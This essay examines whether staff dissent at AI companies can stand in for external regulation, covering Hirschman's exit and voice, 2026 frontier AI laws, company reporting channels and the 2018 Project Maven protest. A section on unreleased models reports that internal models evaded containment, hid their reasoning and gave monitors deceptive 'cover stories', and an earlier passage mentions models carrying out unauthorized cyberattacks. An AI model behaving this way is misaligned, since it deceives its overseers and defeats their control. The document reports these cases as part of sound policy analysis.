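# Internal Dissent at AI Companies as a Substitute for External Regulation

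## What regulators do and what employees might do instead

Internal dissent at an AI company is objection by the company's own staff to what it builds, sells or neglects. It ranges from complaining to a manager to resigning publicly. The best-known early case was in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew it. Since then, employees at AI companies have signed petitions, quit, taken their worries to reporters and lawmakers, and organised unions. Some of these disputes were about pay or harassment, while others were about what the systems can do, how carefully the company tests them, and who gets to buy them. In most industries, questions about the product are handled by external regulation, meaning binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces and that the company does not control.

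Frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable models at any given time, has few rules of that kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes frontier models that have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Suppose a company has trained a model that can plan and carry out such attacks, and its managers intend to release it next month. The engineers who tested the model think the release is reckless, but no official has the power to forbid it. Can the engineers stop it?

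The engineers could also take steps short of stopping the release, such as leaking the test results, slowing the work down, or quitting and embarrassing the company. Each of these would do a different part of a regulator's job, so it helps to consider those parts separately.

### Five tasks

Regulators set standards. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits arsenic in drinking water to 10 micrograms per litre, and utilities must meet that limit even if they think it is too strict. Regulators also check what companies are doing. Federal inspectors work inside American slaughterhouses and examine the carcasses themselves, so the government does not have to rely on the meatpacker's account. In some industries, regulators also decide whether something is allowed at all. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the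 evidence and approved it.

Regulators punish companies that break the rules. Volkswagen, which had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Regulators also have to answer to the public, which gets less attention. When the Federal Communications Commission wants to change a rule for telephone companies, it ordinarily has to publish the proposal, take comments from anyone, and defend the result in court if somebody sues.

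Employees seem well suited to some of a regulator's work and badly suited to the rest. They see test results long before any outsider does, which is most of what monitoring a company requires. The company also needs their labour, so if enough of them refuse to work on something, they are in effect denying permission for it. They cannot fine anyone, though they can cost the company money and damage its reputation. They can demand a standard, but management usually writes it and can rewrite it. Nobody elected them to represent the public.

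Some employees may protest partly because nobody with authority has settled what counts as unacceptable. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter on a decade of AI-related worker activism, finds that people in AI ethics largely agree on the benefits of reducing harm but agree much less on how to identify or address it. It traces a number of collective actions by workers to that disagreement.

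### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most writing on employee dissent borrows its vocabulary from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can try to "change, rather than escape from" what they object to, which he called voice (quoted in Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). Exit is simple, but management has to guess why people left. People who use voice give management their reasons, but doing so takes effort, and management can ignore them.

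In Hirschman's theory, exit and voice affect each other. Easy exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained the loudest had they stayed. His example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks and stopped complaining, and the state treasury covered the losses. The same could happen at an AI company if every safety researcher with doubts quickly leaves for another job.

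Hirschman argued that the option to leave makes people less willing to argue but makes their arguments more effective. An organisation can easily ignore a complaint from someone who can never leave. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, preserves both the option to leave and the willingness to argue. Loyal members put off leaving and argue first, and their threats to quit are hard to dismiss because they plainly want to stay. Once they quit, they can no longer use that threat or attend the meeting where the decision gets made.

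Loyalty can also make dissent less effective. Hirschman discussed the officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed on. They voiced their doubts so regularly that colleagues came to expect their objections, which made them easy to discount.

Hirschman's argument needs adjusting before it is applied to AI, because he mostly had in mind organisations whose managers would like to recover from a decline and need somebody to alert them to it. An AI company whose staff object to a military contract may be thriving, and its managers may understand the objection and disagree with it. In that case, using voice to inform managers achieves nothing. Staff need bargaining power, which depends on the losses they can credibly impose on a company that ignores them. Writing in 2020, Belfield credited the successes of AI activism up to then to a coherent shared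 culture and to the shortage of people with the right skills. Belfield also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, recommending a form of exit by advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to go around.

In practice the dissent takes six main forms:

- An internal complaint goes to a manager, a safety team or an ethics office, and stays inside the company.
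- A petition, often an open letter, shows management how many people share the complaint.
- Refusal to work means keeping the job and declining the project.
- Resignation is exit, though an employee who explains the reason in public adds some voice to it.
- Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company.
- Union action covers bargaining, strikes and other pressure by staff acting through an organisation that represents them as a group.

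Real disputes mix these freely. Belfield reports that 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day in November 2018 to protest against sexual harassment and misconduct. The walkout helped end "forced arbitration" for full-time workers, whose contracts had kept such disputes out of court. Walkouts are a classic union tactic, though Belfield notes that few workers in the industry belong to a union.

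A boycott mixes exit and voice in another way, since the people who leave promise to return if the behaviour changes. That April, 50 researchers had pledged to stop collaborating with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The institute soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The researchers were outsiders, so this was not internal dissent, but they used the mechanism Hirschman described by threatening exit and setting a clear condition for withdrawing the threat.

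### Substitute or complement

Employee dissent can matter a great deal without replacing a regulator. Dissent is a substitute here if it adequately does a regulator's task when no regulator does, even against management's wishes. It is a complement if it works better when a regulator exists, or if it makes the regulator work better.

Suppose an engineer learns that a colleague has faked a safety test. If an inspectorate exists, the engineer can call it, and the inspectors can demand the records and order a new test. The engineer's knowledge then complements regulation and may be very valuable. If there is no inspectorate, the engineer can tell a manager or a journalist and hope that they act. For internal dissent to substitute for regulation, the staff would have to get the test redone themselves while the manager who wanted the fake result was still in charge.

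Two questions sort the cases. Does the mechanism still work when management would rather it did not? And does the result last?

Many apparent successes of internal dissent no longer count once we ask what management wanted. If engineers warn of a flaw and their managers gladly fix it, that is good management, but it does not show what the managers would have done if the fix had cost a year of revenue. Outsiders can find it hard to tell willing fixes from forced ones, because a company that gives in to pressure has good reason to describe the decision as its own.

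Regulation is more durable because a regulator's rule applies to a company's next project, its next chief executive and its competitors, whereas a petition usually concerns one project at one company. Google's employees noticed this within months of the Maven decision, when they learned that the company was secretly developing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. In an email that Belfield quotes, two of them warned anonymously that employees organising against one dubious project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions", and called the approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

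It would be unfair to hold dissent to a standard that regulators do not meet. Agencies miss problems, legislatures repeal laws, and companies lobby. In the definition of a substitute, "adequately" means about as well as a functioning regulator, so a substitute can fail fairly often and still qualify.

### The rules on frontier AI in December 2026

In the United States, the law in force comes from the states, and California moved first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The most advanced developers must publish transparency reports and safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and the law extends protections for whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on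 Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legislative tracker BillTrack50 puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers (November 2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state law does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

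The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

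Congress has passed nothing comparable. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. It gives the government up to 30 days with certain frontier models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order also bars federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance clearance for an AI product, according to Defense One (2026). In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal regime of audits and penalties and displace closely related state laws. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let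 Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published a day later, reported that agreement was hard to reach and that the president still opposed regulation.

The November midterms somewhat changed the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats won both chambers, which they will control from January, and AI became an issue in their contest for Senate majority leader. John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" in a letter released on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Writing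 for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any such bill would still have to survive a presidential veto.

Of the five tasks, these laws most obviously leave out permission. None of the three state laws makes a developer obtain approval before it trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but the company does not need a licence to put it there. Even the FRONTIER Act would fill only part of the gap. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to at least 50 deaths or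 serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. That would be real power, but the government would have to show that the model is dangerous, whereas in drug approval the company has to show that its product is safe.

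The American laws partly cover the other tasks. On standards, companies largely write their own frameworks, so an employee who thinks the company's threshold for a dangerous model is too lax has no official figure to cite. Officials rely mostly on what the companies report, at least until the Illinois audits begin. The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers, and a far smaller share for the largest. The public can read documents but gets no hearing on whether a particular model should go ahead.

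The FRONTIER Act would strengthen several of these points. It would set federal minimum requirements for frameworks and have government-licensed outside verifiers continually assess the very largest developers. But it would do little to connect the new regulator with employees, who know the most. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting a violation. Without one, employees could hardly complement the regulator's work, let alone substitute for it.

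The laws also deal mainly with what a model might do, and hardly at all with which armies or police forces may buy it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes lawful federal activity, and the European law has a military exemption. An employee who objects to a defence contract, as the Maven protesters did, could invoke almost nothing in these laws.

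## How employees notice a problem and raise it inside the company

Most concerns about an AI system start when someone notices a problem at work and tells whoever runs the project. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan divide this process into three steps in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*. The first is identification, in which a worker or an in-house ethicist recognises a harm. The second is the governance decision, in which the company decides whether it accepts that the harm is real, whether any existing rule covers it, and who settles the matter. The third is the response, in which the company fixes the problem or declines to, and the people who raised it decide whether to push further.

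Management normally makes the governance decision, and the ethicists it can consult are its own employees. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, where her job was to find problems with AI systems but not to decide what Google did about them. In 2020 she submitted a paper for internal review that criticised a type of language model central to Google's search business. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, Google then removed her from the company. People close to the case alleged censorship.

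### Three claims to a say

Employees who want to influence the governance decision need to explain why anyone should listen to them. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan catalogued 25 AI-related collective actions from 2010 to 2020 and found that employees justified their say in three ways.

Workers can object to a system on the ground of subjection, meaning that it harms them. Food-delivery riders in China, for example, showed that their apps had told them to ride against traffic on one-way streets to deliver on time. Workers can also claim control over the product of their labour, as Microsoft employees did in 2018 when they asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The last ground is proximate knowledge, the understanding that people gain of a system by building it. In 1986 a group that included 14 AT&T employees wrote to President Reagan about the software for his "Star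 Wars" missile defence. They argued that a program of that size would inevitably contain bugs, that nobody could fully test it, and that the government could not responsibly run it.

Claims based on proximate knowledge, meaning what employees learn by being close to the work, are the most relevant to a regulator because others can check the facts. A claim to control over the product of one's labour is harder to press, since the company usually owns what its employees make. Yet 10 of the 11 actions at Google and Microsoft in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list rested at least partly on that claim. Only two rested on proximate knowledge, and both followed Gebru's departure. The employees mostly objected to what the company did with their work and seldom warned of a hazard that only they could see. The list covers only group actions that reached the news, so it would miss any flaw that an engineer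 reported and a manager quietly fixed.

### One engineer, two reports

An engineer interviewed for *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) went through all three steps in a single project. He was a consultant on software that determined whether properties were eligible for insurance, and the client wanted it to round down their GPS coordinates. If the software dropped everything after the second decimal place of the latitude, for instance, a house could shift on the map by up to about 1.1 kilometres, which might put it on the wrong side of a boundary. The engineer identified the problem when he saw that the software would wrongly deny some people flood insurance.

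He could have made a version of all three claims. He understood what the rounding did, and he had to write the code. He had also lost belongings in a flood, which is close to subjection, although this software had not harmed him.

He suggested that the program return "maybe", as well as yes and no, for a property on the boundary, and that somebody then check it. The client cut him off, said she didn't care, and told him to do the work. In response, his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

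The same engineer had a much better experience when he reported a problem with software that simulated construction cranes. Several high-profile crane accidents had put everybody on edge, so his colleagues welcomed the report, investigated, and traced the problem to a data-entry error. Both times he was raising a technical flaw with a technical fix, but the people in charge of the crane project already feared an accident, while the insurance client did not mind turning people away. The crane report is a good example of employees finding hazards, but it doesn't show that they can get one fixed against management's wishes. The engineer tried to do that with the insurance software and failed.

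### What engineers worry about and what they can do

Widder and colleagues recruited software engineers through Twitter, message boards, the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow and a developer meetup. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They deliberately left "ethical" undefined and asked people whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

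These counts cannot show how common such worries are, because participants volunteered and the researchers were looking for engineers with concerns. Just one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time, so the study is only indirect evidence about frontier AI developers. A survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo gives a rough idea of how widespread regret is. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

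The scope of a concern strongly affected what happened to it. Widder and colleagues sorted concerns by how much of the business they called into question, from a bug to a feature, a whole product, and finally the company's reason for existing. Bugs were the easiest to resolve, since companies generally want their software to work. At the other extreme, an engineer at a payday lender objected to payday lending itself. He expected the founders to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess," so he never saw much point in raising it.

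Engineers tried various tactics when they objected to their work. One was worried about bias and surveillance in a facial recognition project that would identify the person in a picture. He steered the team towards the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by pointing out that they were understaffed. An engineer on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, and he told his manager to write him up or fire him because he would not do it. Management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Others did deliberately poor work, moved to another project or resigned. One person turned down a contract, and the company hired somebody else.

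Widder and colleagues conclude that helping engineers spot ethical problems is of limited use unless they also have the power to resolve them. The interviews support this, but everyone in the study had already spotted a problem, so the study cannot show how many problems engineers miss.

Many of the engineers thought they had to convince product managers, who set a team's priorities. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar roles about generative AI. The managers, however, described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior leaders set, rather than "gatekeepers" who decide what ships. They could review their own team's work or protect users' data without asking anyone, but they needed support from above to delay a product or run an audit. Commitment from leaders and clear company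 principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. An engineer who wants to stop a release therefore has to get the concern past a product manager to an executive, who probably has the strongest reasons to go ahead.

### Whether formal reporting systems work

Large companies also have hotlines and web forms that let employees report problems without going through their managers. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have an internal reporting system for accounting complaints. For a long time, outsiders knew little about how employees used these systems.

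*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems. The data included the type of problem each report concerned, how often managers looked at it and how the review ended, but not what employees had written. Human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting, the reason Congress required the systems, only 0.7%.

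Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. When a company's use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

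Their explanation is that every company has problems, and a busy hotline lets managers deal with them before they get expensive. This is plausible, but the figures are correlations, and a well-run company might encourage reports and also stay out of court for other reasons. Stubben and Welch did find that, among larger companies, those with weaker corporate governance tended to use their systems less.

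Even if the explanation is right, it applies only partly to frontier AI. Managers in the study had a reason to act on a report because a court or an agency might otherwise have penalized them, so the hotlines complemented external regulation. When an employee reports that a model is too dangerous to release and no rule forbids releasing it, managers risk much less by ignoring the report.

### The channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

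OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Employees can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, give an update within 30 days. Investigators collect documents and interview people to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.

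OpenAI prefers that employees first raise AI safety concerns in the normal discussions around research and product launches. If that doesn't work or makes them uncomfortable, they can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If it concludes that they are, it can leave the decision with them. It can also pass the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but it sets no deadline.

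An engineer who thinks a release is reckless might be told that the right people have thought about it and disagree. There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to those people. A compliance officer can find out whether somebody skipped a required test, and OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but the officer would struggle to judge whether a new model is safe. The drawback is that the engineer doubts the judgment of the people who decide.

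The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, had reviewed OpenAI's previous policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them and was the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier developer. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started revising the policy before receiving the recommendations.

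AIWI also found serious gaps in OpenAI's policy. It does not describe how employees who disagree with an outcome can appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee. It is unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal team and the executives. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly reports to officers and directors, but AIWI could not find an explicit commitment to either in the policy. The company may do these things anyway, but an employee could not tell from reading the policy.

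In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower procedure for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing its models and adding safeguards as they become more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, the company that supplied Stubben and Welch's data. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer's own behaviour. Anthropic had not published its policies for other kinds of misconduct. Its website also identifies three main channels for safety concerns, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

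The procedure helps by giving employees a written standard to cite. If the scaling policy requires a test and nobody ran it, an employee can point to the requirement. But an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report.

Google's code of conduct tells employees to take concerns to a manager, human resources or an ethics helpline. In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, among the developers that had not published a whistleblowing policy, along with xAI and Meta. Outsiders therefore could not tell who at Google DeepMind had to answer a safety report, or how soon.

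None of the three companies regularly publishes how many reports it gets or what happens to them. Anthropic came closest. It committed to monitoring its procedure and to internal and external reviews, and it had informally shared some usage information in a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to AIWI. If Stubben and Welch are right, report counts would be useful because a very low count may mean that employees don't trust the system. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

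Employees have some reason to be careful about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. Most people tell their employer first, including 75% of those behind successful cases in 2021, so a high figure is to be expected. Still, an internal report tells the company that somebody is unhappy, and the company may soon identify an anonymous reporter if only four people have seen the test results.

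### Where a concern gets stuck

All of these channels depend on employees knowing there is something to report. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, many employees didn't know about it, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune. The researcher said Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. An internal memo discussed "responsible AI" and military partnerships without explicitly acknowledging the agreement. Some employees had not heard of the open letter against the deal either.

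*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven. She recalled that Google responded to the Maven protest by cracking down on internal communication, closing its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. This is one former employee's explanation of Google's motives, and Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment before publication. Whatever the motive, closing the lists made it harder for employees to learn of a problem from each other or find out whether anyone else had noticed it.

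Large projects divide the work, so each group of workers has proximate knowledge of only one part, and somebody has to put the parts together. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe workers who had to label photographs of the insides of homes, some of which showed people naked or changing their clothes. The workers used an internal message board to raise the possibility that these people did not know anyone was watching them. An engineer who trains a model on the labels may never open the photographs, and the labellers may never learn what the model is for. Companies can also keep parts of a system opaque on purpose, to protect themselves from competitors or public scrutiny.

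Engineers sometimes have to guess how their work will be used. Widder and colleagues interviewed someone who was improving a telecommunications device and knew that its main client was AT&T. He suspected from what the device did that its main use was tracking by the National Security Agency. He had no way to confirm this, and could have given a reporting channel little beyond his suspicion.

Classified work makes problems harder for employees to notice. Once a customer runs a model on a secret network, the developer's employees generally cannot see what people ask it to do. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that colleagues worried about dangerous uses they could neither see nor verify. Engineers can still test the model before delivery and warn that it makes mistakes, but they cannot report that an officer has relied on one. A government inspector with the right clearance could examine how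 the model is being used.

### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, employees at the leading AI companies knew a great deal but had no agreed way to turn what they knew into a decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely or produced a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

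The employees knew this from working inside the companies. Outsiders could not have learned it by using the products, because the companies had not released the models. But the employees' reports are anonymous and second-hand by the time they reach a reader, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it.

The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. In Widder and colleagues' terms, some wanted to fix a bug, and others were questioning the company's reason for existing. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

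Neither company denied that there was a problem. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads research on making models behave as intended, had made a similar point publicly in September, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

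These responses make it hard to argue that management hadn't heard employees' concerns, but they don't show how much the employees influenced its decisions. Anthropic might have delayed because of pressure from staff, or its managers might have wanted to delay all along.

The companies' published reporting channels would not have settled the matter. If an OpenAI employee had reported that a model was too dangerous to release, Compliance would have considered whether the right people were making the decision with enough information, and it might well have found that they were. Anthropic's published procedure deals with breaches of its scaling policy, but an executive can fully comply with that policy while training a model that half the safety team opposes. Employees at both companies could keep arguing with their managers, and the public learned of the argument from a reporter.

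## Project Maven: how a staff protest ended a contract in 2018

In 2018, Google employees publicly protested against Project Maven, a military contract, and the company agreed to let it lapse. The protest is still the strongest example of staff at an AI company stopping a project that their managers wanted.

### What Google had agreed to build

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would flag vehicles, people and buildings in the footage for a human to look at. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the first goal was to recognise as many as 38 categories of object.

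Google joined in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal, which helped keep Google's involvement quiet. When Conger and Cameron asked about the work, a spokesperson said that Google was supplying open-source machine-learning tools for unclassified data, and "for non-offensive uses only". That seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's request to bidders, reported by The Intercept, for technology that would help drone analysts target bombing strikes against Islamic State. Software that identifies a truck is not a weapon, but the military may use it to find trucks to bomb.

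Google also gave its staff a low figure for the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told a company meeting that it was "only" $9 million. The previous September, Aileen Black of the defence sales team had emailed colleagues that Google would get $15 million over 18 months, from a deal worth $25 million to $30 million. Black added that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) treats the $250 million as expected revenue for Google. Black could also have meant the Pentagon's total spending on Maven, which Google would have had to share with other suppliers.

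Google's sales team saw Maven as a route to much bigger contracts. Black called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, the contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was already speeding up Google's security certification, which Black described as "priceless".

### From private complaints to 4,600 signatures

Ben Tarnoff, a writer and tech worker, interviewed one of the protest's organisers, who used the pseudonym Kim. Kim was not a neutral witness, but described in detail how the campaign grew.

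By January 2018, at least a dozen teams knew about Maven, and a group of objectors from cloud, AI, communications and DeepMind had raised concerns with Greene and through official procedures. Human resources and the ethics compliance team dismissed their concerns. After a couple of months, the objectors described the project and their worries about it on Google's internal social network. Greene replied that Maven was strictly non-offensive, and many employees challenged her in the comments.

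News of the contract also spread on an internal mailing list. About a week later, in March 2018, Conger and Cameron published their story in Gizmodo, using sources who were not authorised to talk about the project.

The objectors then helped write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The employees demanded that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (The Washington Times, 2018).

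About a hundred people signed on the first night, and the total passed a thousand within a day. Greene then addressed the criticism at a company-wide meeting, where one employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work and asked what voice employees had besides the question-and-answer session. As Kim remembered it, Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being allowed to ask the question was her voice, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim thought this was true, but it annoyed almost everyone who heard it, and another five or six hundred people signed that day.

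Employees in different offices then came up with their own tactics. Some submitted questions about Maven to every company-wide meeting and got colleagues to vote them to the top. Others kept a list of people who had resigned. Still others posted so many jokes about Maven on Google's internal meme site that executives began using the memes to gauge discontent. Management responded mainly by holding more meetings, including three two-hour sessions that any employee could join. Executives said that ethics was complicated and that they were drafting principles, but could not put the business on hold in the meantime.

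By then employees had stopped believing what executives told them about the contract. On 12 April, Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the military and part of Google's push for JEDI. Kim thought the exposure of management's earlier claims did as much damage as anything the organisers had done. Hundreds of academics also signed a letter supporting the employees, including Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google co-founder Larry Page.

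The reported number of signatures rose through the spring. The Washington Times gives more than 3,100, and *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gives about 4,000 for April. By the start of June there were more than 4,600, according to *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (Firstpost, 2018), a Reuters story. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed about 85,000 people that spring, so roughly one in twenty had signed. At least 13 people had resigned, and more than 700 had joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors.

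On 1 June, Greene told a weekly meeting of Google Cloud staff that there would be no follow-on contract. The organisers had not expected this. Kim said some of them had been getting demoralised because months of campaigning seemed to have achieved so little.

### What the staff won

Employees had asked Google to cancel Maven, but the company kept working on it until the contract ran out in March 2019. Greene pointed out that the contract had always been for 18 months.

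The policy they got was also narrower than the one they had demanded. On 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI Principles that included four kinds of application Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that breaks international norms
- anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with broadly shared principles of human rights and international law

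In the same post, Google said it would continue working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge covered what Google itself designed or deployed, but the employees had wanted it to bind Google's contractors too. The wording was also ambiguous, and Google would decide, for example, whether a program that labels trucks in drone footage counted as a tool for injuring people or for sorting video.

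Google had to apply the principles to Maven in 2019. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that an unnamed company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. According to The Intercept, Walker said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. So Google's engineers stopped building software for Maven, but Google's servers could still run some of the programme.

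That July, employees found that Google's venture fund, Gradient Ventures, had backed a start-up whose technology helped the Army analyse battlefield drone data. Staff told The Intercept (2019) anonymously that the fund's investments seemed to circumvent Google's promise to vet and disclose such work.

### Who carried on with Maven

Google's own algorithms also stayed in use. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, writes that they supported Maven in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended. The Maven team then kept using them while a different company maintained them. The staff petition had not stopped their use, which ended in early 2020 when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work.

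Several other suppliers were available. Anduril, a defence start-up founded by Palmer Luckey, had won a Maven contract by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). AI News (2019) reported that December that Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, had picked up the work. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that stepped in.

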